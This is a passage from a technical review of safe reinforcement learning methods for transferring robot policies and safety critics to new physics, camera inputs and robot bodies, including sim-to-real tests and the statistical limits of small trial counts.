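Randomising the physics in training was clearly not enough. The one-step estimator helped most on the Hopper and Walker2D, which fall over easily, and made little difference on the two steadier robots. Bayesian search, which could try up to 20 settings in any order, found better thresholds but caused 7 to 10 failed trials on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that reward doesn't always rise as the thresholds fall, although their own search assumes it does.

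The method depends on the recovery policy coping with new physics better than the task policy does. Yu and colleagues tested this on three of the robots. In the new environments, the task policy kept them safe for an average of 150 to 300 steps out of 1,000, and the recovery policy for 750 to 1,000. Standing still is much less sensitive to friction and delays than running, but this may not help with other machines, since an aeroplane has no equivalent of standing still. The recovery policy averaged only 750 steps on the Hopper, so starting the search with it in full control isn't completely safe.

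Adjusting a threshold can correct an estimator that is too cautious or too optimistic by about the same amount everywhere, but not one that ranks states in the wrong order, as may happen after a joint fails.

### Inferring the physics from recent steps

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, estimate the new physics while the robot is moving. Beforehand, they train a function encoder, a set of neural networks g₁ to gₖ that each predict the next state. The prediction for a particular environment is a weighted sum of these:

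ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s,a) + … + bₖgₖ(s,a)

The networks stay fixed, and only the weights b depend on the physics. The program calculates the weights from the robot's recent steps by least squares, which is fast enough to repeat as new data arrive.

For example, suppose one network predicts that braking changes a car's speed by −4 and accelerating by +3, as on a dry road. Another predicts −1 and +1, as on ice. If the speed actually changes by −2.5 and +2, each network's prediction must have a weight of 0.5. The program can then predict the effects of actions the car hasn't tried on this surface. The policy also receives the weights as an input, so it can adapt without retraining. Trained networks need not match any recognisable surface.

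A shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and calculates the robot's clearance, which is its distance from the nearest obstacle minus the required minimum. It then subtracts twice an error margin Γ, because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle may both be wrong. If the resulting score is positive, the action counts as safe. If no action passes, the shield picks the one with the highest score.

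The margin comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets a bound using the size of past errors. Kwon and colleagues aim for a margin that errors exceed only 2% of the time. With 100 recorded errors, the basic version of the method uses the second largest as the margin. If that error is 5 cm, an action with a predicted clearance of 12 cm passes and one with 8 cm does not.

The basic version assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is false for a moving robot, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the margin. This version needs errors from the current episode before it can set a margin, so the shield runs without one for the first 100 steps of every episode, when the least information about the physics is available.

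They also prove a bound on the long-run share of steps with a violation:

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

δ is the rate at which errors exceed the margin, and ε̄ accounts for the times when the shield finds no safe action. If the shield always finds one, the bound is 2%, which still allows 20 violations in a 1,000-step episode. That bound is useful where a violation means brushing a hazard, but much less useful where a violation breaks the robot.

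The experiments used two small simulated robots with four tasks each. In training, Kwon and colleagues drew gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping from a range of 0.3 to 1.7, presumably as multiples of the normal values. They tested on values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with extra obstacles. The shield worked best when combined with a training penalty for actions with high expected cost. This combination consistently balanced reward and violations well, and increased computing time by 5% to 45%. Two of the six comparison algorithms also kept violations low but earned less reward.

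The comparison algorithms received the true values of the hidden parameters, so they had more accurate information about the physics than the shielded agent did. The shielded agent's advantage must therefore come from the shield and the penalty. The comparison doesn't show how much the inference contributes. Measuring that would require testing the same shield with fixed weights.

Kwon and colleagues' shield looks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors build up over longer periods. It could detect that a heavy robot is about to hit something, but not that the robot started braking too late, so the policy must already have learned to slow down in time. The shield also needs a formula for clearance, so it wouldn't be easy to apply to failures such as dropping a cube.

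### Treating doubt as danger

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) treats uncertainty about the physics as a reason to be careful. Its method, CARL, trains several models of the dynamics on environments with different hidden physics, along with models that predict whether a state is a failure. In a new environment, the dynamics models predict a range of outcomes for each plan. An ordinary planner would choose the plan with the best average outcome.

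CARL has two versions that are more pessimistic. One averages only the worst half of the predicted rewards. Suppose the predicted rewards are 10, 10, 10 and −20 for a fast turn and always 2 for a slow one. The fast turn has the higher ordinary average, 2.5 against 2. But its worst half averages −5, while the slow turn's still averages 2, so CARL turns slowly. The other version keeps the ordinary average but subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of failure. Both versions keep training the dynamics models on the target, so the range of predictions narrows and the robot becomes less cautious as it learns.

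On HalfCheetah with a disabled front foot, the version with the failure penalty reached a reward of about 1,400 in ten episodes, with the fewest failures of any method. The same type of model without pessimism reached nearly 1,200, and the version that used only low rewards reached 750. In a task where a robot hand rotates two balls, the reward-based version dropped balls of every size more often than the model without pessimism. Pessimism therefore helped most when the pretraining data labelled failures separately from reward.

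In the driving task, the car's width changed rather than its handling. After training on widths of 0.05 to 0.1, only the version with the failure penalty could complete a turn at 0.2. It drove slowly, swung wide, and sometimes reversed mid-turn. Widening the car is closer to changing the definition of failure than to changing the physics. The state includes the car's position but not its width, so a wider car touches the road's edge in states that used to be safe.

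CARL's limits are clearest in pole balancing. It trained on pole lengths of 0.4 to 0.8. At lengths of 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in nearly every episode, and CARL earned more reward only because it failed later. It also used more of the track to keep the pole up, which lowered the risk of dropping the pole but raised the risk of running off the end.

Luo and colleagues got a different result on HalfCheetah and Ant, where CARL had few violations because it made little progress on the task. They attribute the limited progress to CARL's planner. A low failure count for a pessimistic method therefore means little unless the robot also makes progress. Researchers have since tried other pessimistic methods, including SPiDR and SOOPER, on physical robots.

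### Practising under disturbances

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prepare for new physics entirely in advance. They extend the guide policy of Yang and colleagues, whose safety proof requires the safety-related physics to stay the same. During pretraining, they interfere with the guide's actions:

executed action = (1 − α) × guide's action + α × disturbance

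When α = 0.29, a steering command of 1.0 combined with a disturbance of −0.5 becomes 0.565. For the guide, this is much like driving a heavier robot or driving on a slippery floor. The disturbance can be random noise or come from an adversary that learns to maximize cost. Zubia and colleagues also tried rewarding the guide for varied actions.

Their theorem states that if the possible target dynamics are bounded, there is some distance δ such that a guide that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the pretraining ones is also safe on the target. This is true almost by definition, since the proof makes δ large enough to include every possible target. The theorem doesn't determine how large α must be to reach that δ, and a guide that is safe over such a wide range may not exist. It also covers only the guide, not the student that learns the new task.

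Zubia and colleagues tested the guides by multiplying the robot's mass and friction by values between 0.5 and 1.5, in 64 combinations. The table shows the expected cost in the worst combination for guides trained with random noise.

| Noise α | Task 1 (limit 5) | Task 2 (limit 8) | Task 3 (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.06 | 843 | 353 | 635 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
| 0.17 | 781 | 693 | 725 |
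| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 96 | 859 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 272 | 834 |

Noise made some guides far more robust, but only two stayed within the cost limit in the worst case, both on the simplest task. The costs also fluctuated as α increased. Zubia and colleagues warn that they trained too few guides to tell which noise level is best.

A guide that was safe by itself did not always reduce the student's cost. On Task 1, the guide with α = 0.29 was safe by itself in all 64 combinations, but in the worst combination, a student using it had 195% more cost in its first training period than a student learning from scratch. For students that choose actions at random from a learned distribution, every guide led to more cost than learning from scratch in the worst case, by 19% to 264%. On average over the 64 combinations, most of the guides reduced the cost.

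The handover rule may explain this. The student controls the robot until the first violation, so the guide may take over when the robot is already sliding towards an obstacle, a situation the guide would never have got into by itself. Using a safety critic to hand over earlier might help, but the change in physics could also make a critic trained on the original physics inaccurate.

The best result came from Task 2, where mass was 1.5 times its original value and friction was half. A student with a robust guide was safe almost from the start and earned more reward early on than one with an ordinary guide. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one selected guide and one combination of mass and friction.

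### Whether the critic should take the action as an input

A safety critic that takes both state and action as inputs learns the physics implicitly, as part of its values. The alternative is a critic that rates only states, paired with a separate model that predicts the next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* compares the two on a simulated four-legged robot. Each critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright for a fixed number of steps, and a shield uses the prediction to correct the policy's actions.

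Both critics were trained on flat ground with randomised physics. On uneven ground with pushes twice as strong, the robot did better with the state-action critic. The state-only critic relied on a model with the simulator's standard settings, which didn't match the randomised robot. In one run, the model's prediction lowered the safety estimate to about 0.5, although the state that followed had a value close to 1, so the shield corrected the robot unnecessarily. But when random noise often disturbed the robot's actions, the state-only critic did better. The researchers think this is because the noise enters the state-action critic directly.

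The comparison partly tests the model, not just the type of critic, because the model was not updated on the target. A state-only critic with a model like Kwon and colleagues' might do better, but even a perfect model would correct only the first step. The critic's value for the next state still depends on what happens afterwards. For example, a robot that can recover from a certain position on flat ground may be unable to recover from it on a slope.

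Among critics with horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, the 25-step critic (half a second) performed best overall, while the 50-step critic tended to be too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. This fits the earlier bound, in which errors in the dynamics add up as a critic gives more weight to the distant future.

The state-action critic also got worse on new terrain. With pushes on flat ground, it rated 8% of unsafe episodes as safe, compared with 18% on uneven ground. (The overall accuracy that the paper reports, about 60%, doesn't fit these error rates, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.)

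### What the methods need from the target

The methods differ a lot in how much a designer has to risk on the target before they work.

| Method | What adapts on the target | Target data | Failures in those data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Critic and recovery policy | 100 to 40,000 recorded steps, then practice | 15 to 11,200 steps in violation before practice starts |
| Yu and colleagues | Two thresholds | One trial per setting | At most two failed trials |
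| Kwon and colleagues | Weights of the dynamics model, error margin | Recent steps | None required |
| Zhang and colleagues | Dynamics models | 10 episodes in most tasks | None required, but nearly every episode with long poles |
| Zubia and colleagues | Only the student | None for the guide | None required, but the student may cause many |

Recording failures on the target gives a critic the most direct evidence about the new physics, so it's not surprising that MESA can cope with something as drastic as a dead joint. Inferring the physics from ordinary movement is more attractive for a robot that must not fall, but ordinary movement may not reveal the changes that matter for safety. For example, a car that brakes gently may slow down the same way on ice as on a dry road, and the difference appears only when it brakes hard.

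MESA's agent and Zubia and colleagues' student learn a task in the new environment, so their policies keep changing and may start taking actions that the critic or guide wrongly allows. Yu and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues instead deploy policies that have finished training, so their good results are evidence for safer deployment under new physics, but not for safe learning there.

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers also chose the same kind of change for training and testing. MESA is trained on robots with one dead joint and tested on a robot with a different dead joint. Kwon and colleagues vary the same five physical parameters in both stages, but vary them further in testing. A designer who trains a robot for worn joints would not have this advantage if the robot encountered a wet floor instead. Yu and colleagues' switch between physics simulators is a partial exception,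 because the two programs differ in many details that nobody chose individually. Of these tests, it is probably the closest to moving from a simulator to a real robot.

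## Tests on physical robots, camera images and new robot bodies

A real robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once, including friction, motor delays, lighting and camera noise, and nobody knows exactly by how much. Tests on physical robots can therefore show whether a method copes with differences that its designers did not choose.

### A practice stage between simulator and robot

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, trained a four-legged robot to cross rooms without hitting furniture, using only colour images from its own camera. They divided the work into three stages:

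1. In the Sim stage, a task policy and a backup policy learn in a wide variety of randomised simulated rooms, where collisions do no harm. The backup policy comes with a safety critic.
2. In the Lab stage, the agent adapts to more realistic rooms, similar to those where it will work. The backup policy takes over whenever the critic predicts that the task policy's action would make a collision unavoidable.
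3. In the Real stage, the robot runs both policies in real rooms, and the critic still decides which one is in control.

The critic and both policies therefore carry over from one stage to the next.

This critic estimates a distance instead of a probability. Let ℓ(s) be the robot's margin in state s, such as its distance from the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a collision. The critic then satisfies

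Q(s,a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max Q(s′,a′)}

where the maximum is over the next action a′. As γ approaches 1, Q becomes the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. High values mean safety here, the reverse of the critics described earlier. If the robot passes a table at 5 cm, the critic learns a lower value than if it passes at 50 cm. A failure indicator is 0 in both cases, so a critic trained on it learns nothing from the near miss.

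This critic reduced violations by up to 77% in Lab training and up to 38% in testing, compared with the critics from SQRL and Recovery RL. The Lab stage in these experiments was a more realistic simulator, so the collisions during training were simulated too.

Hsu and colleagues also calculate a lower limit on how well the robot will do in rooms it has never seen. They use PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which applies to a collection of policies rather than a single one. Their policies take a random input, and different inputs lead the robot around obstacles by different routes. Sim training produces a starting distribution over these inputs, and Lab training adjusts it. A standard bound of this kind is

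success rate in new rooms ≥ success rate in Lab rooms − √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

N is the number of Lab rooms, δ is the probability that the bound is wrong, and KL measures how far Lab training has moved the distribution from its starting point. With 1,000 rooms, δ = 0.01 and KL = 5, the subtracted term is 0.083, so a success rate of 95% in the Lab guarantees about 87% in new rooms. With KL = 50, the guarantee drops to 78%. Good pretraining in Sim helps because Lab training then has to move the distribution less, which keeps KL small.

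The calculated lower bounds on the success rate were between 70% and 90%, so even under the best bound, up to one run in ten could fail. The bounds also hold only if the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, which is doubtful if the Lab rooms are simulated and the real camera produces different images.

The physical test covered 10 indoor spaces with three runs in each. With 30 runs, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough for a rough check of the calculated limits, but 30 runs are too few to detect rare collisions.

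### A penalty where simulators disagree

A realistic intermediate simulator takes a lot of computation to run. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) transfers a policy from simulation to the robot without one, and with no further training.

The usual way to prepare a policy for a physical robot is to train it in many simulators with randomised physics and keep its average cost below a limit. A policy can meet this limit on average and still exceed it in some simulators. If its cost is 0 in nine simulators and 50 in the tenth, its average cost of 5 satisfies a limit of 10, but the real robot may resemble the tenth simulator.

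SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost during training:

c(s,a) + λ v(s,a)

To calculate v, the method runs the same action in several simulators with different physics and adds up the variances of their predictions for each part of the next state. Suppose three simulators predict speeds of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second after gentle braking, but 1, 2 and 3 after a sharp turn. The variances are 0.01 and 1, so with λ = 2 the penalties are 0.02 and 2. The policy learns to avoid sharp turns because their outcome is uncertain, even if no simulator predicts a crash.

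The safety theorem starts from a bound on how much the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average difference in dynamics

Here the difference is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one prediction must move to match the other. For the earlier example of a car one centimetre from its simulated position, this distance is 0.01, whereas the total variation was 1. But the bound now depends on L, which measures how steeply the future cost changes between neighbouring states and can be very large at the edge of the braking distance.

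If the penalty is at least as large as the extra term, any policy that satisfies the limit in simulation also satisfies it on the robot. But the designer knows neither L nor the true difference in dynamics. As and colleagues prove that if this difference is bounded, some λ makes λv large enough, but finding that λ requires some knowledge of the real robot. Also, v does not reflect errors that all the simulators share, such as leaving out a delay in the motors.

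In one simulated race-car experiment, the training simulator lacked some physical effects present in the test simulator. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the cost limit.

In hardware tests, As and colleagues ran SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car in five trials and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in ten. SPiDR met the cost limit on both. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real robots. SPiDR's caution did not reduce the car's reward, because the faster policies from ordinary randomisation often overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling, while RAMU, an earlier robust method, succeeded in only 12%. RAMU ran with its default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed that gap.

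SPiDR transfers only the policy. The penalty is used only during training, and no critic checks the robot's actions, so nothing intervenes if the policy makes a mistake.

SPiDR's theorem limits the expected discounted cost. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, instead bound the probability of staying safe for a whole run, in a more specific setting. Their example is a drone whose tilt determines how it moves. The policy trains on a simplified model in which it can set the tilt directly, and on the full drone, a separate controller tries to follow the requested tilt. The probability of staying safe for the whole flight is at least

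1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

Here δ is the failure probability allowed in the simplified model, e₀ is the initial error in the tilt, and α is the fraction of the error that remains after each step. D is a limit on the total change in the requested tilt, β is how much each change adds to the error, and L is how strongly the error affects the drone's movement. With δ = 0.01, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0.05, α = β = 0.5 and D = 1, the drone stays safe with probability at least 0.88. With D = 10, the lower bound is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. A long flight with many changes of direction can easily have a large D.

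### Learning on the robot itself

Unlike SPiDR, which finishes training its policies before they are put on the robot, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot keep learning. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data and falls back on it when a new action looks too risky.

The agent may take an action a at step t if

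cost so far + γᵗ Q(s,a) < d

where d is the cost limit. Q estimates the future cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, plus a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. It may take an action with an estimated cost of 3, but if the estimate is 5, the cautious policy acts instead. Like ProSh, this rule tracks a budget.

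After each episode, SOOPER updates a model of the robot's dynamics, recalculates Q, and trains the new policy inside the model. A simulated episode ends wherever the cautious policy would have taken over, with a final reward equal to a low estimate of the reward that policy would get from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the cautious policy whenever it can safely get more reward on its own. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from these states reduce the uncertainty penalty in Q, which allows the agent a wider range of actions.

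SOOPER transfers a policy, and its cost critic keeps changing as the robot collects data. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof requires a cautious policy that is safe under the real dynamics and a model whose error margins are correct everywhere. The experiments used a group of neural networks as the model and based the error margins on their disagreement, which does not guarantee that the margins are correct everywhere.

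They first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with cautious policies trained under different dynamics. SOOPER kept the cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and on each it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. All the methods, including the advantage-based rule described earlier, started from the same cautious policy, so the results reflect how each method used it.

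SOOPER's physical test used a race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its motors and position-tracking system. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. Recovery RL's surgical robot also learned on hardware, but SOOPER tested transfer more directly because the car's starting policy came from a simulator. The test included no other learning method for comparison, so we can't tell how much the fallback rule contributed.

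### Critics inside a learned world model

There is no simulator for some failures. For example, it is hard to simulate a soft bag of sweets accurately, or to write a formula for how close the bag is to spilling. Researchers can instead train a world model on recordings of the robot. An encoder network converts each camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and a second network predicts how an action changes that state.

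People label the recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier learns to predict the labels from the latent state. The critic then trains on sequences generated by the world model, using the recursion above with the classifier's output as the margin ℓ. It can therefore train on thousands of imagined spills without the robot causing any more real ones. But it can only learn about dangers that the world model predicts, and recordings of intact bags don't show how a bag tears.

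*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose encoders trained on large image collections can support such a critic. In one simulated task, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. In another, a car had to reach a goal without entering hazards.

They compared two ways of checking an action. In the first, the critic rates the action directly. In the second, called lookahead, the world model predicts the next latent state and the critic rates that state. The table gives the average number of steps in violation per episode, over 50 episodes.

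| Encoder | Humanoid: frozen, critic | Humanoid: fine-tuned, critic | Humanoid: frozen, lookahead | Car: frozen, critic | Car: fine-tuned, critic | Car: frozen, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, image summary | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 48.6 | 30.7 | 68.8 |
| DINOv2, all image patches | 3.5 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 57.7 | 35.8 | 35.2 |
| VC-1 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 53.5 | 19.4 | 77.4 |
| R3M | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.1 | 73.4 | 48.5 | 35.6 |
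| ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 54.8 | 19.7 | 60.4 |

Without a filter, there were 5.0 violations per episode for the humanoid and 61.1 for the car. Filters built on several of the frozen encoders barely reduced violations or even increased them. Fine-tuning the encoder along with the critic reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. These also covered a simpler car task and an encoder trained with the world model. The DINOv2 summary was the most consistent. VC-1 had no consistent advantage over R3M, although it had done better in earlier research on general robot control.

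Fine-tuning also made the car too cautious. Without a filter, the car reached its goal in every episode, but with the fine-tuned encoders in the table it did so in only 20% to 32% of episodes. Some of the reduction in violations probably came from the car not going where the hazards were.

Lookahead works well only if the world model makes good predictions. With all the DINOv2 image patches, the model's predictions for the humanoid were accurate, and lookahead roughly halved the violations. With R3M, the predictions were poor, and lookahead caused four times as many violations as the critic alone. For the car, R3M with lookahead appears to do well, but the car never reached its goal. Fine-tuning the encoder changes the latent states, which makes the existing world model unusable. Retraining the world model takes a long time, so a fine-tuned encoder with the critic alone is usually the better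 choice.

Direct rating is also much faster than lookahead. In tests by Nakamura and colleagues, a critic rated 7,600 possible actions in about 10 milliseconds. Lookahead took 115 milliseconds for 30 actions and ran out of memory at 50.

### Teaching the critic about task actions

A critic trained only on a safety policy's behaviour is trained on few of the task actions it later has to evaluate, as the bag example showed. To correct this, Nakamura and colleagues take half of the critic's training data from a task policy. This requires a task policy that already exists and stays fixed while the critic trains. An agent that is still learning a new task has no such policy yet, so its designer would have to use an older one and hope that the new policy behaves similarly.

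They tested the remedy on a physical robot arm that held the closed end of an open bag of sweets and followed a fixed, unsafe lifting motion. They ran each filter ten times. With the critic trained without task data, the arm moved erratically and spilled the sweets in two runs. With the critic trained on task data as well, it slid the bag safely along the table. Two spills are limited evidence, but the erratic movements also suggest that the first critic was evaluating actions that were rare in its training data.

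Their filter, LatentCBF, also intervenes differently. Instead of handing control to the safety policy, it looks for the action closest to the proposed one that does not use up too much of the remaining margin. With a small allowance ε for errors, an action must satisfy

Q(s,a) − ε ≥ α × (Q of the safest action − ε)

If the safest action has a value of 0.45, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the filter accepts any action with a value of at least 0.39. The filter works only if the critic's values fall gradually as danger increases. A classifier's output usually jumps from safe to failed, so most actions look equally safe until it is almost too late. Nakamura and colleagues therefore add a training term that discourages sudden jumps in the classifier's output.

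In the main test, a learned policy tried to pick up the bag, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Safe but not lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Hands control to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Closest safe action, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Every filter prevented all the spills, but only LatentCBF also helped the robot do its job. LatentCBF and the filter that hands over control used the same critic, so the increase from 38% to 80% came from how the filters intervene. The evidence for adding task data comes from the smaller test with the fixed lift.

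### Choosing the constraint after training

These critics learn one definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the constraint while the robot is in use, by supplying an image of what to avoid. For example, a robot sweeping a table might have to keep objects out of one corner today and collect them there tomorrow.

The critic takes the latent state of the user's image as an extra input. During training, the method picks random images from the recordings and treats each one as a possible failure, so the critic learns to avoid many situations. The margin is the negative of the similarity between the robot's current latent state and the image's. Similarity between raw latent states often doesn't match what people consider similar, so Agrawal and colleagues train an additional network to bring out the features relevant to failure.

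The user also has to decide how similar a state must be to count as a failure. The method sets this cut-off with conformal prediction, using pairs of images that show the same kind of failure. With 100 pairs and a target of catching 95% of failures, it ranks the pairs from most to least similar and uses the similarity of the 96th. If that is 0.7, any state that scores 0.7 or higher counts as a failure. The user can make the robot more or less cautious by changing the target, without retraining the critic.

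The 95% guarantee covers recognising a failure in an image, but not predicting one. Agrawal and colleagues use the same cut-off for the critic's predictions and assume that the critic's errors are small.

In tests with a simulated car and a physical arm sweeping objects, the adjustable filter did about as well as filters trained for a single constraint. This is more direct evidence that a filter can handle a changed definition of failure than the successor-feature experiments, which kept the definition fixed. However, the method only works for failures that are visible in a single image, such as objects in the wrong corner, and not for failures such as an arm moving too fast.

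### One critic for several robot bodies

Two robots can need different actions to avoid the same obstacle. If both move their hands along the same path, one may miss a box while the other hits it with an elbow. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained a single critic and safety policy for several two-armed robots. The networks receive a list of features for each moving part of the robot, including its position, orientation and speed, and compare its location with the surrounding scene. The same network processes every part, so it can handle arms with different numbers of joints.

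The experiment used five simulated robots and five tasks, with a box in the robot's way that its planner ignored. Each filter was trained on four robots and tested on the fifth without further training. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision.

| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on the other four | Filters whose training included this robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
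| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 44.4% | 13.3% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 60.4% | 57.1% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 56.0% | 29.3% |
| Average | 64.1% | 49.8% | 39.8% |

The filter transferred to four of the five new bodies, but it made collisions more frequent on Piper. The Franka-Panda is the hardest test because it has seven joints per arm, while the others have six. The filter brought only a small improvement on the Franka-Panda, but versions without the added features all did worse than no filter. ARX-X5 and UR5-WSG had fewer collisions when they were left out of training, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

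Filters trained on a single robot had an average collision rate of 54.4% on the other four. Training on four robots instead of one reduced the collision rate by 4.6 percentage points, but results within each group typically varied by about 8 points. The filters trained on four robots also started with four times as many recorded movements, so more data may explain part of the benefit. On the robots used in training, the single-robot filters did slightly better, with a collision rate of 37.6%.

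Even these results may overstate the transfer, because the filter relies on a frozen encoder whose training data may have included the held-out robots. A collision rate of about 50% is also far too high for use. One possible cause is the critic's discount of 0.9. At 25 steps per second, this gives an event one second away a weight of only 0.07, so the critic may react too late to stop a moving arm. Tabbara and colleagues have not yet tested the filter on physical robots.

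### What so few trials can rule out

After n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. The last column of the table gives this limit for each physical test, assuming that no trial failed. It therefore shows the strongest conclusion each test could support, not its actual result.

| Study | What reaches the robot | Physical trials | Failure rate still possible |
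|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Critic, task policy and backup policy | 30 | 10% |
| As and colleagues, race car | Policy | 5 | 45% |
| As and colleagues, Go1 | Policy | 10 | 26% |
| Wendl and colleagues | Policy, with a critic that keeps learning | 5 training runs | 45% |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Critic and safety policy | 60 | 5% |

If the Go1 ran ten trials with each of five separately trained policies, the limit drops to about 6%. But trials that share a policy or starting position tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

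These tests can still reveal large differences, such as the one between SPiDR and RAMU on the Go1, but small differences take many more trials to detect. Reliably telling a method that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 2% of the time takes about 590 trials with each. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure.

The trials are also too short to show much about gradual changes such as a draining battery or a loosening joint. In a laboratory, a person can usually stop the robot and reset it, which makes some outcomes look safer than they would be elsewhere. For example, a robot arm that stalls while holding an open bag counts as safe if someone comes to take the bag away. SOOPER also needs the car to return to a starting position after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues name learning without such resets as an open problem.

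None of these tests could detect a failure rate of one in a thousand runs. At that rate, a robot that makes 100 runs a day would fail about once every ten days.
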